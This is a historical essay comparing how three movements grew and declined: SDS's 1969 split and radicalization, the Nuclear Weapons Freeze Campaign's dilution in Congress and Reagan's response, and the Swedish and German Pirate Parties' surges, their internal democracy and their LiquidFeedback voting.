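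PL's opponents responded by becoming more like it. By the spring of 1969 the national office was calling itself a "national collective". According to the *spring 1969* chapter, it adopted positions that all leaders had to follow and weeded out people who sympathized with PL. Staughton Lynd, a historian who had chaired the 1965 march, warned that both sides were trying to recruit revolutionary cadres from SDS regardless of the harm to SDS. Neither side offered much to students who had joined to oppose the war.

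SDS split at its national convention in Chicago in June 1969. PL kept one organization called SDS, with its own officers in Boston. The rival Revolutionary Youth Movement kept the national office but soon split too. Its best-known faction was Weatherman, which believed that white Americans should take up armed struggle in support of revolutions abroad and black militants at home. Rothstein traces much of Weatherman's strength before the convention to Michigan and Ohio, where the regional staff had created chapters that shared Weatherman's politics.

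Neither successor kept many of SDS's members. Sale estimates that by the summer of 1970, PL's version had two or three thousand members and perhaps a dozen strong chapters. Weatherman fought the police in Chicago during the Days of Rage in October 1969 and began going underground the following February. It sold the national office's files to the Wisconsin State Historical Society for $300. On 6 March 1970, a bomb that Weatherman members were assembling in a New York townhouse exploded and killed three of them. The group, which had between 100 and 200 members, then bombed a series of public buildings.

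Student protest, meanwhile, kept growing. A Harris survey found that 58 per cent of American students, more than four million people, took part in demonstrations in May 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the killing of four students at Kent State University. The movement was then at its largest, but SDS, which had done the most to start it, could no longer recruit anyone from it.

### Why SDS became revolutionary

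The escalation of the Vietnam War is the best explanation for why so many students moved left. Sale reports that by the end of the decade, national surveys found more than a million people in the universities who called themselves revolutionaries. That is at least ten times the highest estimate of SDS's membership, so events inside SDS cannot account for most of the shift. The war also radicalized the leaders before the newcomers arrived. At the April 1965 march, Paul Potter, then SDS president, told the crowd "we must name that system" and change it, although the official call had asked only for an end to the war. But the war cannot explain why a few members took up bombing when almost no one else who opposed it did.

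The best evidence for the effect of press coverage is the surge of October 1965 and the new meaning of "participatory democracy", both of which concern who joined SDS and what they expected. The link between coverage and Weatherman is weaker, since some of Weatherman's leaders had years of experience in the movement. Police arrested Bill Ayers at a sit-in at the Ann Arbor draft board in October 1965, and he was a national officer by the time he helped lead Weatherman. Four years of watching protest fail to stop the war probably affected him more than the way television had first presented SDS.

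The FBI had informers in SDS. Ross cites evidence that they had heavily infiltrated one new region, in upstate New York, around 1966, and one of the Weathermen indicted by a grand jury in 1970 turned out to be an informer. According to Myers, the FBI and CIA also encouraged violence, but he says government interference accelerated after the Pentagon march of October 1967, more than a year after prairie power had won. Sale thinks repression did so much damage in 1970 because the organizations of the left were already unstable. The FBI may well have worsened the feuds of 1968 and 1969, but the earlier changes are hard to blame on it.

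The entry of Progressive Labor (PL) into SDS explains the form of the final conflict better than it explains the violence, since the bombers came from the faction that had formed against PL. Carl Oglesby, SDS president in 1965–66, blamed the adoption of Marxist-Leninist theory for cutting the organization off from American reality, and PL did much to spread that theory. But PL's own tactics were fairly conservative. It disapproved of marijuana and the youth culture, and on some campuses its members opposed the student strike of May 1970.

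Weak structure doesn't explain why SDS members came to want a revolution, and Rothstein concedes that better rules would not have solved all of the group's problems. Better rules might still have made it harder for a minority to take over. Michael Useem's study of draft resisters in Boston, which Ross summarizes, describes a group that opposed the same war and grew without an abrupt change of policy or leadership. Many of its recruits joined as liberals and became radicals, but experienced organizers worked closely with them and became their friends. The study covers only one city, and resisting the draft required much more of people than joining SDS did, so the recruits may have been more committed from the start. Still, the comparison suggests that SDS would have become more radical in any case, but that its founders need not have lost control of it so completely.

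## The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, 1980 to 1987

In 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build some 20,000 more warheads. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked both countries to halt the buildup. Several of its organizers had campaigned against the Vietnam War and did not want to repeat the 1960s. They succeeded in that the campaign never turned revolutionary and no faction captured it, even though a 1982 rally for the freeze was about thirty times the size of the march that made SDS famous. Members of Congress did, however, change its demand.

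### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the campaign's founding document, got into arms control as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on a nuclear test ban had broken down because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. According to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a chapter by the historian Bradford Martin, she wondered why the two sides didn't compromise on five.

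In 1979 several American peace groups were calling on the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes how Forsberg urged a meeting of activists that December to make the demand of both countries. If they did, she said, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She had earlier suggested also demanding an end to military intervention abroad, but dropped the idea.

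Four organizations published Randall Forsberg's "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. In four pages of plain language, it proposed a "mutual freeze" in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft built mainly to carry them. Because the freeze would bind the Soviets too, opponents could not easily call it surrender. It was also simple enough that people could argue over it without knowing anything about missile types. A local organizer interviewed for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* remembered thinking, "This is something I could talk to my neighbor about."

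Under the freeze, neither side would have to give up a weapon it already had, and reductions would come later. This was too moderate for some pacifists. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organization, says its New England staff had a "soul-searching discussion" about backing a demand that fell short of abolition before deciding it was an important first step.

The freeze would have stopped every new American nuclear weapon then in development, including the ten-warhead MX missile and the missiles that NATO planned to station in Europe. The proposal also relied on the claim that the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* explains that the Soviets had more and larger land-based missiles, while the Americans had more warheads and far more long-range bombers. Ronald Reagan, who became president in January 1981, argued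 that the Soviets were ahead and that a freeze would lock in their lead.

Public support for a freeze depended on whether it would favour the Soviets. Martin cites a poll in which 72 per cent supported a freeze, but roughly the same proportion opposed one that would leave the Soviets with an advantage. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that a yes-or-no ballot question could not capture such reservations. That is a fair criticism of the ballots, but it doesn't show that the Soviets had the advantage.

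### A small office and many local groups

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would first win over peace organizations, then major interest groups, then the wider public, and only after that enter electoral politics.

Local activists upset the timetable almost immediately. In western Massachusetts, they put a freeze proposal on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980, to the dismay of the movement's leaders. Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, and Frances Crowe of the American Friends Service Committee then worked to get it passed. It carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted, including 30 of the 33 that chose Reagan for president the same day, according to the historian Henry Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

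Peace groups founded the national campaign at a conference at Georgetown University in March 1981. Some delegates wanted to use the freeze to attack American militarism, including intervention in the Third World. Others wanted a freeze for its own sake and feared that broader arguments would put people off. Forsberg shared the broader aims but wanted the movement to be "very middle class". The conference decided to focus on the freeze and on slow public education.

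The campaign's national organization was loose. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) describes a coordinating body with limited staff, an annual conference and a committee of state and local organizers. Kehler became its first coordinator. The organizers turned down East Coast peace groups' offers of office space and set up in St. Louis, Missouri, to show that the campaign belonged to the middle of the country.

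Local groups did most of the work. They took resolutions to town meetings, churches, unions and city councils, and adapted the argument to their neighbours. The group in Lincoln, Nebraska, told farmers that military spending was taking money from agricultural programmes. Nick and Jo Seidita started the California campaign after reading a magazine article about the Massachusetts vote. By Wittner's count, the campaign was established in about three-quarters of the country's congressional districts by mid-1982.

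This arrangement probably spared the St. Louis office the kind of backlog of unanswered mail that had overwhelmed SDS, because newcomers could join a local group and start collecting signatures. But the office had little power to make anyone wait, including activists in Massachusetts and senators in Washington.

### The surge of 1982

The campaign grew in response to several developments rather than a single event. Reagan began a large military build-up, and members of his administration talked about fighting and even winning a nuclear war. More than 100 books on nuclear dangers appeared between 1980 and 1982. In April 1982 a separate organization, Ground Zero, held a week of talks, films and vigils in 650 communities.

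In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered a freeze backed it. A *Newsweek* poll that month found that 60 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze but 43 per cent had never heard of the campaign, so support for the idea had spread further than awareness of the campaign.

On 12 June an estimated 750,000 to one million people marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York. The lower figure is Martin's. It was the largest political rally the country had seen. Established peace and disarmament groups organized it, among them the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which dated from the 1950s. Around the same time, the Freeze campaign delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

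That autumn, ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on a freeze. About a third of the national electorate was eligible to vote. Nine of the ten states approved it, including Montana and North Dakota, and Arizona rejected it. Wittner reports that six polls in 1982 and five in 1983 found almost the same result, and that the 1983 polls averaged 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against.

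The closest of the big contests was in California, where Proposition 12 passed by 52 per cent to 48. Volunteers had collected more than 700,000 signatures to put it on the ballot. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who paid for much of the campaign, brought in media consultants and direct-mail specialists, and had the wording changed. He added a guarantee that the United States would be able to verify Soviet compliance, and removed a passage about spending the savings on social needs, because polling suggested it might cost almost 10 per cent of the vote. With a margin of four points, he may well have been right. (Michigan and New Jersey kept similar passages and still voted yes.)

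Many local activists resented Willens for making decisions in Los Angeles and expecting northern California to follow them. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and one activist told the journalist Paul Loeb that it had failed to build networks that could produce 100 letters to a congressman at short notice. Because the organization expected to lobby Congress for years, it needed those networks more than a television audience.

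### Staying respectable

At their first meeting, Willens told Kehler that the movement had to "scrap the 1960s retreads". Kehler was a 1960s activist himself, and veterans like him continued to run much of the campaign, but they kept their pasts in the background. They relied on petitions, referendums, lobbying and lawful rallies, and left civil disobedience to others.

They also looked for supporters who were clearly not radicals. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, and George Kennan, an architect of American policy towards the Soviet Union, endorsed Forsberg's proposal. The evangelist Billy Graham spoke in favour of a freeze, and a Gallup poll found that evangelicals supported it by more than three to one, although the Baptist preacher Jerry Falwell campaigned hard against it. The Catholic bishops never formally endorsed the campaign's proposal, Cortright notes, but in 1983 they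 called for a halt to new nuclear weapons in nearly identical words.

The organizers had Republican sponsors in Congress from the start. Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon and Representative Silvio Conte of Massachusetts introduced the first freeze resolutions in March 1982 with two Democrats, Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Edward Markey. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* reports that seven Republicans voted with the majority when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze 26 to 9.

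Their respectability helped when Reagan attacked the campaign. In October 1982 he said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze, and in November he said "foreign agents" had helped "instigate" the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence of Soviet control. Support in the polls hardly changed between 1982 and 1983, so the charge did little visible damage. Similar accusations had helped silence the British abolitionists in 1793, when their country was at war.

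Martin argues that the campaign was too moderate. Its lack of a militant wing capable of direct action, he writes, encouraged politicians to co-opt it and gave them little reason to make real concessions. This is plausible but hard to test, because sit-ins and arrests might also have driven away the churches, the Republicans and some of the voters who narrowly passed Proposition 12.

### What Congress did to the demand

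Forsberg had planned for the campaign to spend several years building local strength before it went to Congress. Kennedy and Hatfield acted much sooner, and Cortright says the campaign had little choice but to go along. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202 and adopted a substitute that put reductions first. Democrats made large gains in the November elections, and freeze supporters claimed credit for 20 to 30 seats. On 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

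By then the text had changed a great deal. The table compares Forsberg's proposal, as she explained it in the Call and in a 1982 magazine article, with the two congressional versions. The last column draws on extracts the National Academies printed and on the bill summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*.

| | Forsberg | Kennedy–Hatfield, March 1982 | House resolution, May 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
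| Start of the freeze | Immediate | Both governments "decide when and how" | An "immediate" freeze is an aim of arms talks, but the governments still decide "when and how" |
| Coverage | Warheads, missiles, and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them | Warheads, missiles and other delivery systems | The same, plus air defences against bombers and systems that threaten missile submarines |
| Replacing old weapons | Allowed, with the same type | Not mentioned | Allowed one for one, with the same type |
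| New American weapons before an agreement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Explicitly allowed |
| New missiles in Europe | Stopped | Not mentioned | NATO's 1979 decision on them stands until there is an agreement |
| Reductions | A later step | Follow the freeze | Must follow within a set time, or the freeze ends |

The first and most important change came from the campaign's allies. Kennedy and Hatfield wrote "decide when and how", which allowed a member of Congress to vote for a freeze without wanting one soon. The word "gradual" had a similar effect in the Commons resolution of 1792. The abolition committee rejected that compromise at once, whereas the Freeze campaign accepted the softer wording and worked to get it passed.

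Opponents made most of the later changes. Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution* reports that Representative Henry Hyde of Illinois led the resistance in a debate that took 42 hours over six days. Reagan's supporters added a condition that the freeze would lapse without arms reductions, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. The day after the vote, Reagan said the resolution was "greatly improved" but that he still could not support it (Reagan Library, 1983).

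Some of the amendments were less damaging than they look. Forsberg had allowed for replacing worn-out weapons. The permission to build new weapons before an agreement only spelled out what a two-sided freeze implied, since she had never asked the United States to stop alone. That permission was still politically useful because it let members support both the freeze and the weapons. Soon after the vote, Congress authorized money for the MX.

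The campaign's simplicity had left room for amendments. The National Academies point out that no authoritative, detailed statement of the proposal existed, and that state, local and congressional versions differed in scope. Voters could agree on a brief proposal, but legislators had to decide how to treat submarines, spare parts and aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. A detailed text might have made it easier for the campaign to say which amendments it could not accept.

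Even a stricter text would not have produced a freeze, because the resolution was not binding and the Republican-controlled Senate set aside Kennedy's version, 58 to 40, in October 1983. That December the campaign's national conference decided to press Congress to stop funding warhead tests and the testing and deployment of new ballistic missiles, as long as the Soviets halted theirs too. Members of Congress could no longer back both the campaign and the MX missile, and fewer of them supported the campaign.

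### Reagan's answer

White House staff had been discussing how to respond since the spring of 1982. Maar found memos in Reagan's presidential library in which one aide advised against deriding people whose beliefs might have moral roots. Another argued that the administration would not succeed in "co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement" unless it adopted "freeze language". Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran a group that sent officials around the country to speak against the freeze.

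Reagan's language changed quickly. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In June he opened the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks with the Soviet Union. Because he was proposing deep cuts, he could argue that a freeze did not go far enough. The early talks achieved nothing, but they gave worried voters a reason to think the government was dealing with the problem.

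In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against incoming missiles. Critics called it "Star Wars". The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him the previous July, partly as a "uniquely effective reply" to advocates of a freeze. Reagan was now promising to remove the nuclear danger, while the campaign had offered a way to stop it from growing.

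Maar thinks the campaign never recovered from this announcement, and that popular support for a freeze began to fall after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. The polls don't clearly confirm the second claim, since average support was the same in 1983 as in 1982. It seems more likely that people still agreed with the freeze but felt less need to act.

In *How to Save the World*, David Meyer, a sociologist who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the Freeze, argues that people stop mobilizing when political institutions appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. A campaign that wins a partial response therefore has a harder time drawing the next crowd. Meyer rejects accounts, such as Downs's, that rely on public fatigue or a natural cycle.

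### The 1984 election and the merger with SANE

The Democratic Party endorsed the freeze in the summer of 1982, and all its major presidential candidates supported it in 1984. The campaign's electoral arm, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat Reagan. Some activists preferred Jesse Jackson in the primaries, while the more pragmatic ones backed Walter Mondale, who won the nomination.

The campaign probably could not have avoided taking a side, because one candidate promised to negotiate a freeze and the other had spent two years fighting it. But it had built its case on appealing to both parties, and in California it had won on the same day that voters elected a Republican senator who opposed Proposition 12. Now its prospects depended on a single Democrat, and even his party's platform had weakened the demand by promising temporary halts to some kinds of testing and deployment before the negotiation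 of a full freeze.

In 1984, Mondale did not make arms control the central issue, and Reagan campaigned as a man of peace and won in a landslide. Voters had approved the freeze in districts Reagan carried in 1980, and by 1984 he had adopted much of the movement's language, so the many people who saw his victory as a rejection of the freeze were mistaken.

National press coverage had already fallen sharply after 1983, and the campaign shrank. How far the wider movement shrank is in dispute. Cortright, who directed SANE at the time, says that its membership kept rising after 1984 and that a parallel campaign helped to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. In another interview held by WGBH, an activist insisted that a "vast movement" was still at work in schools and churches, where reporters did not look. Both had an interest in saying so, but local work of that sort would indeed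 have been easy to miss. (Sociologists later studied which peace groups survived these years.)

In 1987 the Freeze campaign merged with SANE. The merged organization, now called Peace Action, worked on a wider range of issues than the single demand that had brought in the newcomers. Around the same time, the strategy of cutting off money began to work. After several years of lobbying, both houses of Congress voted to stop funding nuclear tests. This was much closer to what Forsberg had asked for than the 1983 resolution, although the Cold War was ending by then and the vote was easier to win.

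### Absorbed, or influential?

Meyer's *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993) uses the Freeze to argue that the American system of government is good at wearing movements down. The system divides power among many bodies and gives some challengers easy access to them, with many opportunities for ritual participation. As a result, it tends to "fragment, coopt, and dissipate" dissent. The Freeze's history fits this argument well. The campaign gained access through Kennedy and Hatfield but lost its deadline, the House gave it a vote with no legal force, and the Democrats gave it a candidate who lost.

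Wittner judges the campaign much more favourably. He points out that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. In the autumn of 1983, amid protests in America and Europe, Reagan told his secretary of state that if "arms control remains an issue" he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. By the early 1990s the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and had reduced their stockpiles. Maar and Cortright also think the campaign pushed Reagan towards negotiation.

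Other historians credit Reagan himself, who they say had always sincerely opposed nuclear weapons. Maar replies that Reagan generally left nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control. The two accounts could both be true, since a president who disliked nuclear weapons may have needed a political reason to overrule his staff. George Bush, whom ZNetwork quotes, held instead that Reagan's military build-up had broken the Soviet Union, and that if the country had listened to the "nuclear freezers" it would "still have the Cold War today".

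Meyer's later work agrees with Wittner more than his 1993 article might suggest. In *Randy Kehler's life* (Politics Outdoors, 2024), he writes that Reagan offered the Soviets arms control proposals to weaken the movement. He also argues that the return to arms control gave Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, room to carry out reforms. In *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors, 2026), he calls the outcome "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible".

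The evidence of the campaign's influence is strongest for Reagan's change of language, because the memos show the motive and the timing fits. It is weaker for the treaties, which came after the campaign's peak and required a Soviet leader willing to sign them. Wittner argues that Western peace activists also influenced Gorbachev, and Gorbachev said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. But those organizations came from many countries, and nobody has found a way to separate the American campaign's influence from that of the others.

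## The Swedish and German Pirate Parties, 2006 to 2013

The Nuclear Freeze Campaign depended on sympathetic politicians to bring its demand to Congress, and they changed it. The Pirate Parties of Sweden and Germany avoided that problem by running their own candidates. But a party with seats in parliament has to vote on schools, taxes and airports as well as on its founding issue, and voters want to know its views in advance.

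Both parties grew out of a dispute over digital copying. People could share music, films and software at almost no cost, and governments responded with stricter copyright enforcement and more internet surveillance. The Pirates wanted to legalize non-commercial copying, reform patents and protect privacy online. Their surges are unusually easy to date because a court verdict and an election triggered them and parties keep membership registers.

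### Sweden's free members

Rick Falkvinge founded the Swedish Pirate Party in January 2006. That year the police raided the servers of The Pirate Bay, a popular file-sharing site. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Party Leader Rick Falkvinge Resigns on 5th Anniversary* credits the protests that followed with making the party a political force. About 10,000 people joined, but the party won only 0.63 per cent of the vote in that September's general election. *Die Piratenpartei* (Hensel and Klecha, 2013), a study mainly of the German party, reports that the Swedish party's membership later fell to 5,000.

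The Swedish party recovered while parliament debated bills on surveillance and copyright and four men behind The Pirate Bay stood trial. It had about 15,000 members on 17 April 2009, when the court sentenced the four to a year in prison. Another 3,000 people joined in the next seven hours, according to Boing Boing's *Swedish Pirate Party membership surges after Pirate Bay verdict* (2009). By the European election on 7 June, the party had about 50,000 members, making it Sweden's third-largest by membership. It won 7.1 per cent of the vote and one seat, and gained a second seat when the Lisbon Treaty took effect.

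The Swedish party won 0.65 per cent of the vote in the general election of September 2010. By February 2011 its membership had fallen to 16,000, according to The Local's *Pirate Party losing wind as membership drops* (2011). Anna Troberg, who had just succeeded Falkvinge as leader, said the party had never expected to keep everyone, because it was not equipped to look after so many new members at once. She also said it had more active members than before, but gave no figures.

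Joining the party was free, whereas Sweden's parliamentary parties charged a fee (The Local, 2012). Free membership inflates a count in two ways. First, people can join as a gesture. In October 2012, after the police raided another file-sharing site, Tankafetast, the site sent all its visitors to the Pirate Party's website, and membership jumped again. Second, people who lose interest have no subscription to cancel, so they stay on the list until their membership lapses or someone deletes their names. The Swedish figures therefore show when enthusiasm began much better than when it ended.

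Some of this support seems to have been shallow. About six million Swedes voted in 2010, so the party's 0.65 per cent share was roughly 39,000 votes, fewer than the number of members it had claimed the year before. Some of those members may have been too young to vote, but others evidently joined the party and then did not vote for it.

The Swedish party kept to its founding issue throughout this period. The Local's *Introducing the Pirate Party* (2010) lists copyright, patents and data retention as the key points of the party's election platform. The party began to take positions on other subjects only in 2012, so message drift cannot explain its collapse.

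### Germany's two surges

The German party began in September 2006 with 52 people at c-base, a Berlin club popular with hackers. They took 13 of the 16 sections of their constitution almost word for word from the Free Democrats, an established liberal party. By the spring of 2009 the party had 1,500 members.

The German Pirate Party first surged after a bill was proposed to block websites showing child sexual abuse. The bill's opponents accepted its aim but argued that blocking would not work and would open the way to wider censorship. Parliament passed the bill in June 2009, two days after the deadline for signing a petition against it. The party grew to more than 11,000 members within months and won 2.0 per cent of the vote in the federal election that September. For the next two years it got about 2 per cent in one state election after another.

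On 18 September 2011, the German Pirate Party won 8.9 per cent of the vote in Berlin, and all 15 of its candidates entered the state parliament. National membership rose from about 12,000 to more than 34,000 by the end of 2012. In the spring of 2012 the party entered three more state parliaments with between 7.4 and 8.2 per cent of the vote, according to Piratenpartei Rheinland-Pfalz's *Pressemappe Oktober 2013* (2013). National polls that April put it as high as 13 per cent, and *Der Spiegel* reported that nearly one German in three could imagine voting for it, according to *Warum sind die Piraten untergegangen?* (2013), a set of slides on the party's decline. But in the federal election of September 2013 it won 959,177 votes, or 2.2 per cent, below the 5 per cent a party normally needs to enter parliament.

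The party had very little capacity to absorb this growth. Hensel and Klecha, who interviewed more than 100 party representatives and observed its meetings, found that the federal party could afford only a poorly paid press officer and a part-time office manager. It qualified for about €1.5 million a year in state funding but could not claim the money, because it had to raise an equal amount itself. Dues were normally €4 a month, and only between half and two-thirds of the 34,000 members, perhaps 17,000 to 23,000 people, paid them. The others stayed on the register and lost only their vote at party conferences, so charging a fee had not solved the problem of inflated counts.

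### From one issue to a full programme

At a party conference in Chemnitz in 2010, the German Pirates decided to develop policies on every major subject and endorsed a basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Hensel and Klecha report that the members who had joined during the 2009 surge were decisive. Many of them had entered politics to fight website blocking, but they cared less about copyright than the founders did, and some already paid for their music and videos. They wanted the party to talk about schools, universities and insecure jobs.

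This was message drift that members voted for. Many early members complained that the party was neglecting its original cause. Only 560 people attended, about one member in twenty. The decision came a year before the Berlin election, so the press attention of 2011 and 2012 cannot have caused it.

That attention did make the lack of policies more embarrassing, because once the Pirates had seats, journalists and rival parties expected them to have a position on everything, including the euro and foreign policy. In each state election, more than 40 per cent of Pirate voters named social justice as the deciding issue, close to the figures for the Social Democrats and the Left. The party had said so little about social justice that voters could read their own hopes into it.

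The resulting programmes were patchy. The Schleswig-Holstein branch took almost half of its state programme from other branches, and the Saarland programme had a chapter on animal welfare. Topics got long sections when members had the interest and energy to write about them. The party left the design of the basic income to a proposed parliamentary commission.

A third group of members arrived after the Berlin victory. They were often older and less comfortable online, and many cared little about the founding issues. Some hoped for a paid position, while others were bored with conventional politics. Longer-standing members responded by mentioning the year they had joined when they introduced themselves at meetings.

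### Whoever could get to the conference

The German Pirates let any paid-up member attend, speak and vote at national conferences instead of using delegates, but members had to pay for their own travel and accommodation. Attendance rose from 560 at Chemnitz to 2,023 at Bochum in November 2012, but the Bochum figure was only about 6 per cent of the membership.

The location of the German party's conferences seems to have affected its leadership elections. In 2011 the party met in Heidenheim, in the south-west, and chose Sebastian Nerz from nearby Tübingen as its chairman over Christopher Lauer from Berlin. In 2012 it met in Neumünster, in the far north, and replaced Nerz with Bernd Schlömer, a northerner. Two elections are too few to prove that location decided them, but some members complained that the system favoured people with money and free time.

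Size created another problem. The book of motions for the Bochum conference ran to almost 1,500 pages, and the opening vote on the agenda effectively eliminated more than 95 per cent of the motions. A motion on the programme needed a two-thirds majority, and the rules did not allow amendments, so members could accept or reject a text but not negotiate over it.

People who understood the procedure had a large advantage in these meetings. At Bochum, a motion on economic policy looked likely to fail when several members and employees of the Berlin parliamentary group urged the hall not to reject it. The official running the vote, who belonged to the same circle, said people could safely approve parts of it even if they preferred a rival motion, since the rival would come up later. He did not mention that under the adopted agenda it probably would not. An experienced delegation leader at a conference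 of delegates might have noticed this and warned the others, but newcomers in a hall of 2,000 individuals had little chance of working it out in time.

The open National Council meetings of SDS had given organized groups a similar advantage, but among the Pirates it went increasingly to the party's own elected politicians. Members of the state parliaments had salaries, staff and access to research services, and within about a year they were setting much of the party's agenda. Michels would have expected this, though the organizations he wrote about took decades to reach that point.

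### LiquidFeedback

The party hoped software could let everyone take part without travelling. From 2010 it used LiquidFeedback, an online system for proposing policies, discussing them and voting. A member posted a proposal in a subject area such as environmental policy, and others could post competing ones. If a proposal won initial support from 10 per cent of those who had signed up for the area, it went to a vote.

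Members who lacked the time or knowledge to vote could delegate their votes to someone else. They could delegate on a single issue, a whole subject area or everything, and take the vote back at any time. Delegates could pass on the votes they had received. If Anna delegates to Ben, and Ben delegates to Clara, Clara casts three votes. If Ben then withdraws his delegation, Clara has only her own vote, and Ben has two, his and Anna's.

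Because votes could be passed along such chains, a few people accumulated many of them. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the system's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013, which covered 13,836 users and almost half a million votes. Most users held no delegated votes, but 38 held more than 100 at some point. Members do not seem to have chosen delegates mainly for their opinions. Before a delegation, a member and their future delegate had voted the same way 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a random pair.

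Kling and colleagues concluded that these "super-voters" used their power wisely, because they often voted with the majority and overturned fewer results than they could have. This is reassuring about the outcomes but doesn't show that the power was legitimate. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), a theoretical paper on delegated voting, points out that there is still a case for spreading power more evenly even when super-voters behave well. Many Pirates had made up their minds long before this research. After a 2011 conference for which members had prepared proposals in the system, members argued over whether super-voters made the system undemocratic, and many users became inactive.

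LiquidFeedback also exposed a conflict between two of the party's principles. Members could use pseudonyms, which made it hard to rule out manipulation. Requiring real names would have created a permanent record of each member's political opinions, the kind of record the party existed partly to oppose. In September 2012 the software's developers publicly distanced themselves from how the party was using it.

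A more basic problem was that LiquidFeedback results were not binding. About 11,000 members had registered by early 2013, but a typical vote drew only 400 to 700 votes, including delegated ones, and conferences often reached different conclusions. Members could support a claim about the party's view with a conference resolution, a LiquidFeedback result, a working group's position or the mood on a mailing list, and these might conflict. The elected board could not decide which view was the party's, because members expected it to stick to administration. Some board members' annual reports listed how many letters they had labelled. When a board member made a political statement, many members attacked both the statement and the person's right to make it.

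### The public disputes

The Pirates conducted much of their business online and in public, so reporters could follow their quarrels in detail. The Berlin parliamentary group argued openly about its leadership at its first meeting. It later hired a mediator and set up a weekly closed session to discuss personal conflicts. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the tabloids seized on suggestive messages that some of the party's state legislators had posted on Twitter. When the group's chairman advised them on how to communicate, some members accused him of helping to suppress free speech.

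Two disputes on the national board did more damage. Johannes Ponader, the political director, gave up his unemployment benefit, and an appeal for donations to cover his living costs divided the party. Julia Schramm, another board member, had received a large advance for a book. When pirated copies appeared online, her publisher had them taken down, and many people concluded that a leading Pirate was siding with the copyright industry. Schramm resigned from the board, and Matthias Schrade left at the same time in protest against Ponader.

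### Why the voters left

The simplest explanation for the collapse is that larger parties took over the Pirates' issue, and this fits Sweden reasonably well. Hensel and Klecha say that the other Swedish parties moved towards the Pirates' demands, and the Pirates acknowledged in their manifesto (Piratpartiet, 2010) that both main blocs claimed to protect privacy. But public attention was fading at the same time, and the available figures cannot separate the two effects.

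The explanation is much weaker for Germany. After 2009 the established parties gave internet policy more attention, and parliament set up a commission on it. The Greens and Social Democrats debated the subject at conferences in late 2011. The Pirates' best polls came after this. In the summer of 2013, revelations about American spying made surveillance a major issue in the federal campaign, but the Pirates won only 2.2 per cent.

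Protest voting explains more of the party's loss of support. About two-thirds of Pirate voters in the German state elections said they had chosen the party out of disappointment with others. In North Rhine-Westphalia it gained an estimated 90,000 votes from the Social Democrats, 80,000 each from the Greens and the Left, 70,000 from people who had not voted before and 60,000 from the Christian Democrats. These voters had little in common except dissatisfaction, and no programme could have pleased them all. This explains why they could leave easily, but not why they began to leave in the spring of 2012.

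The German Pirate Party's early decline in 2012 looks more like the fading of a novelty than a reaction to any one scandal, though the disputes certainly did not help. Emnid's monthly polls put the party at 12 per cent in April, and its support then fell one point at a time to 7 per cent in mid-September, when Schramm's book came out. Each change was within the margin of error, but the direction was consistent. Marina Weisband's departure in April may have contributed, as she was the party's best-known representative on television. Support then halved from 6 per cent in October to 3 per cent in December, and by then the disputes were probably driving voters away.

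In both countries the party ended up with almost exactly the share of the vote it had won at the national election before its breakthrough:

| | Sweden | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| National election before the breakthrough | 0.63% (2006) | 2.0% (2009) |
| Best-known result | 7.1% (European election, 2009) | 8.9% (Berlin, 2011) |
| Next national election | 0.65% (2010) | 2.2% (2013) |
| Members just before | 15,000 | 12,000 |
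| Members at the peak | 50,000 | 34,000 |
| Members after the next national election | 16,000 (February 2011) | 31,000 (October 2013) |

The Swedish party kept its narrow demand and the German party adopted a full programme, but neither held on to its new voters. The full programme may have helped the Germans in 2011 and 2012, since many of their voters cared about social justice, but it also meant that members no longer agreed on what the party was for.

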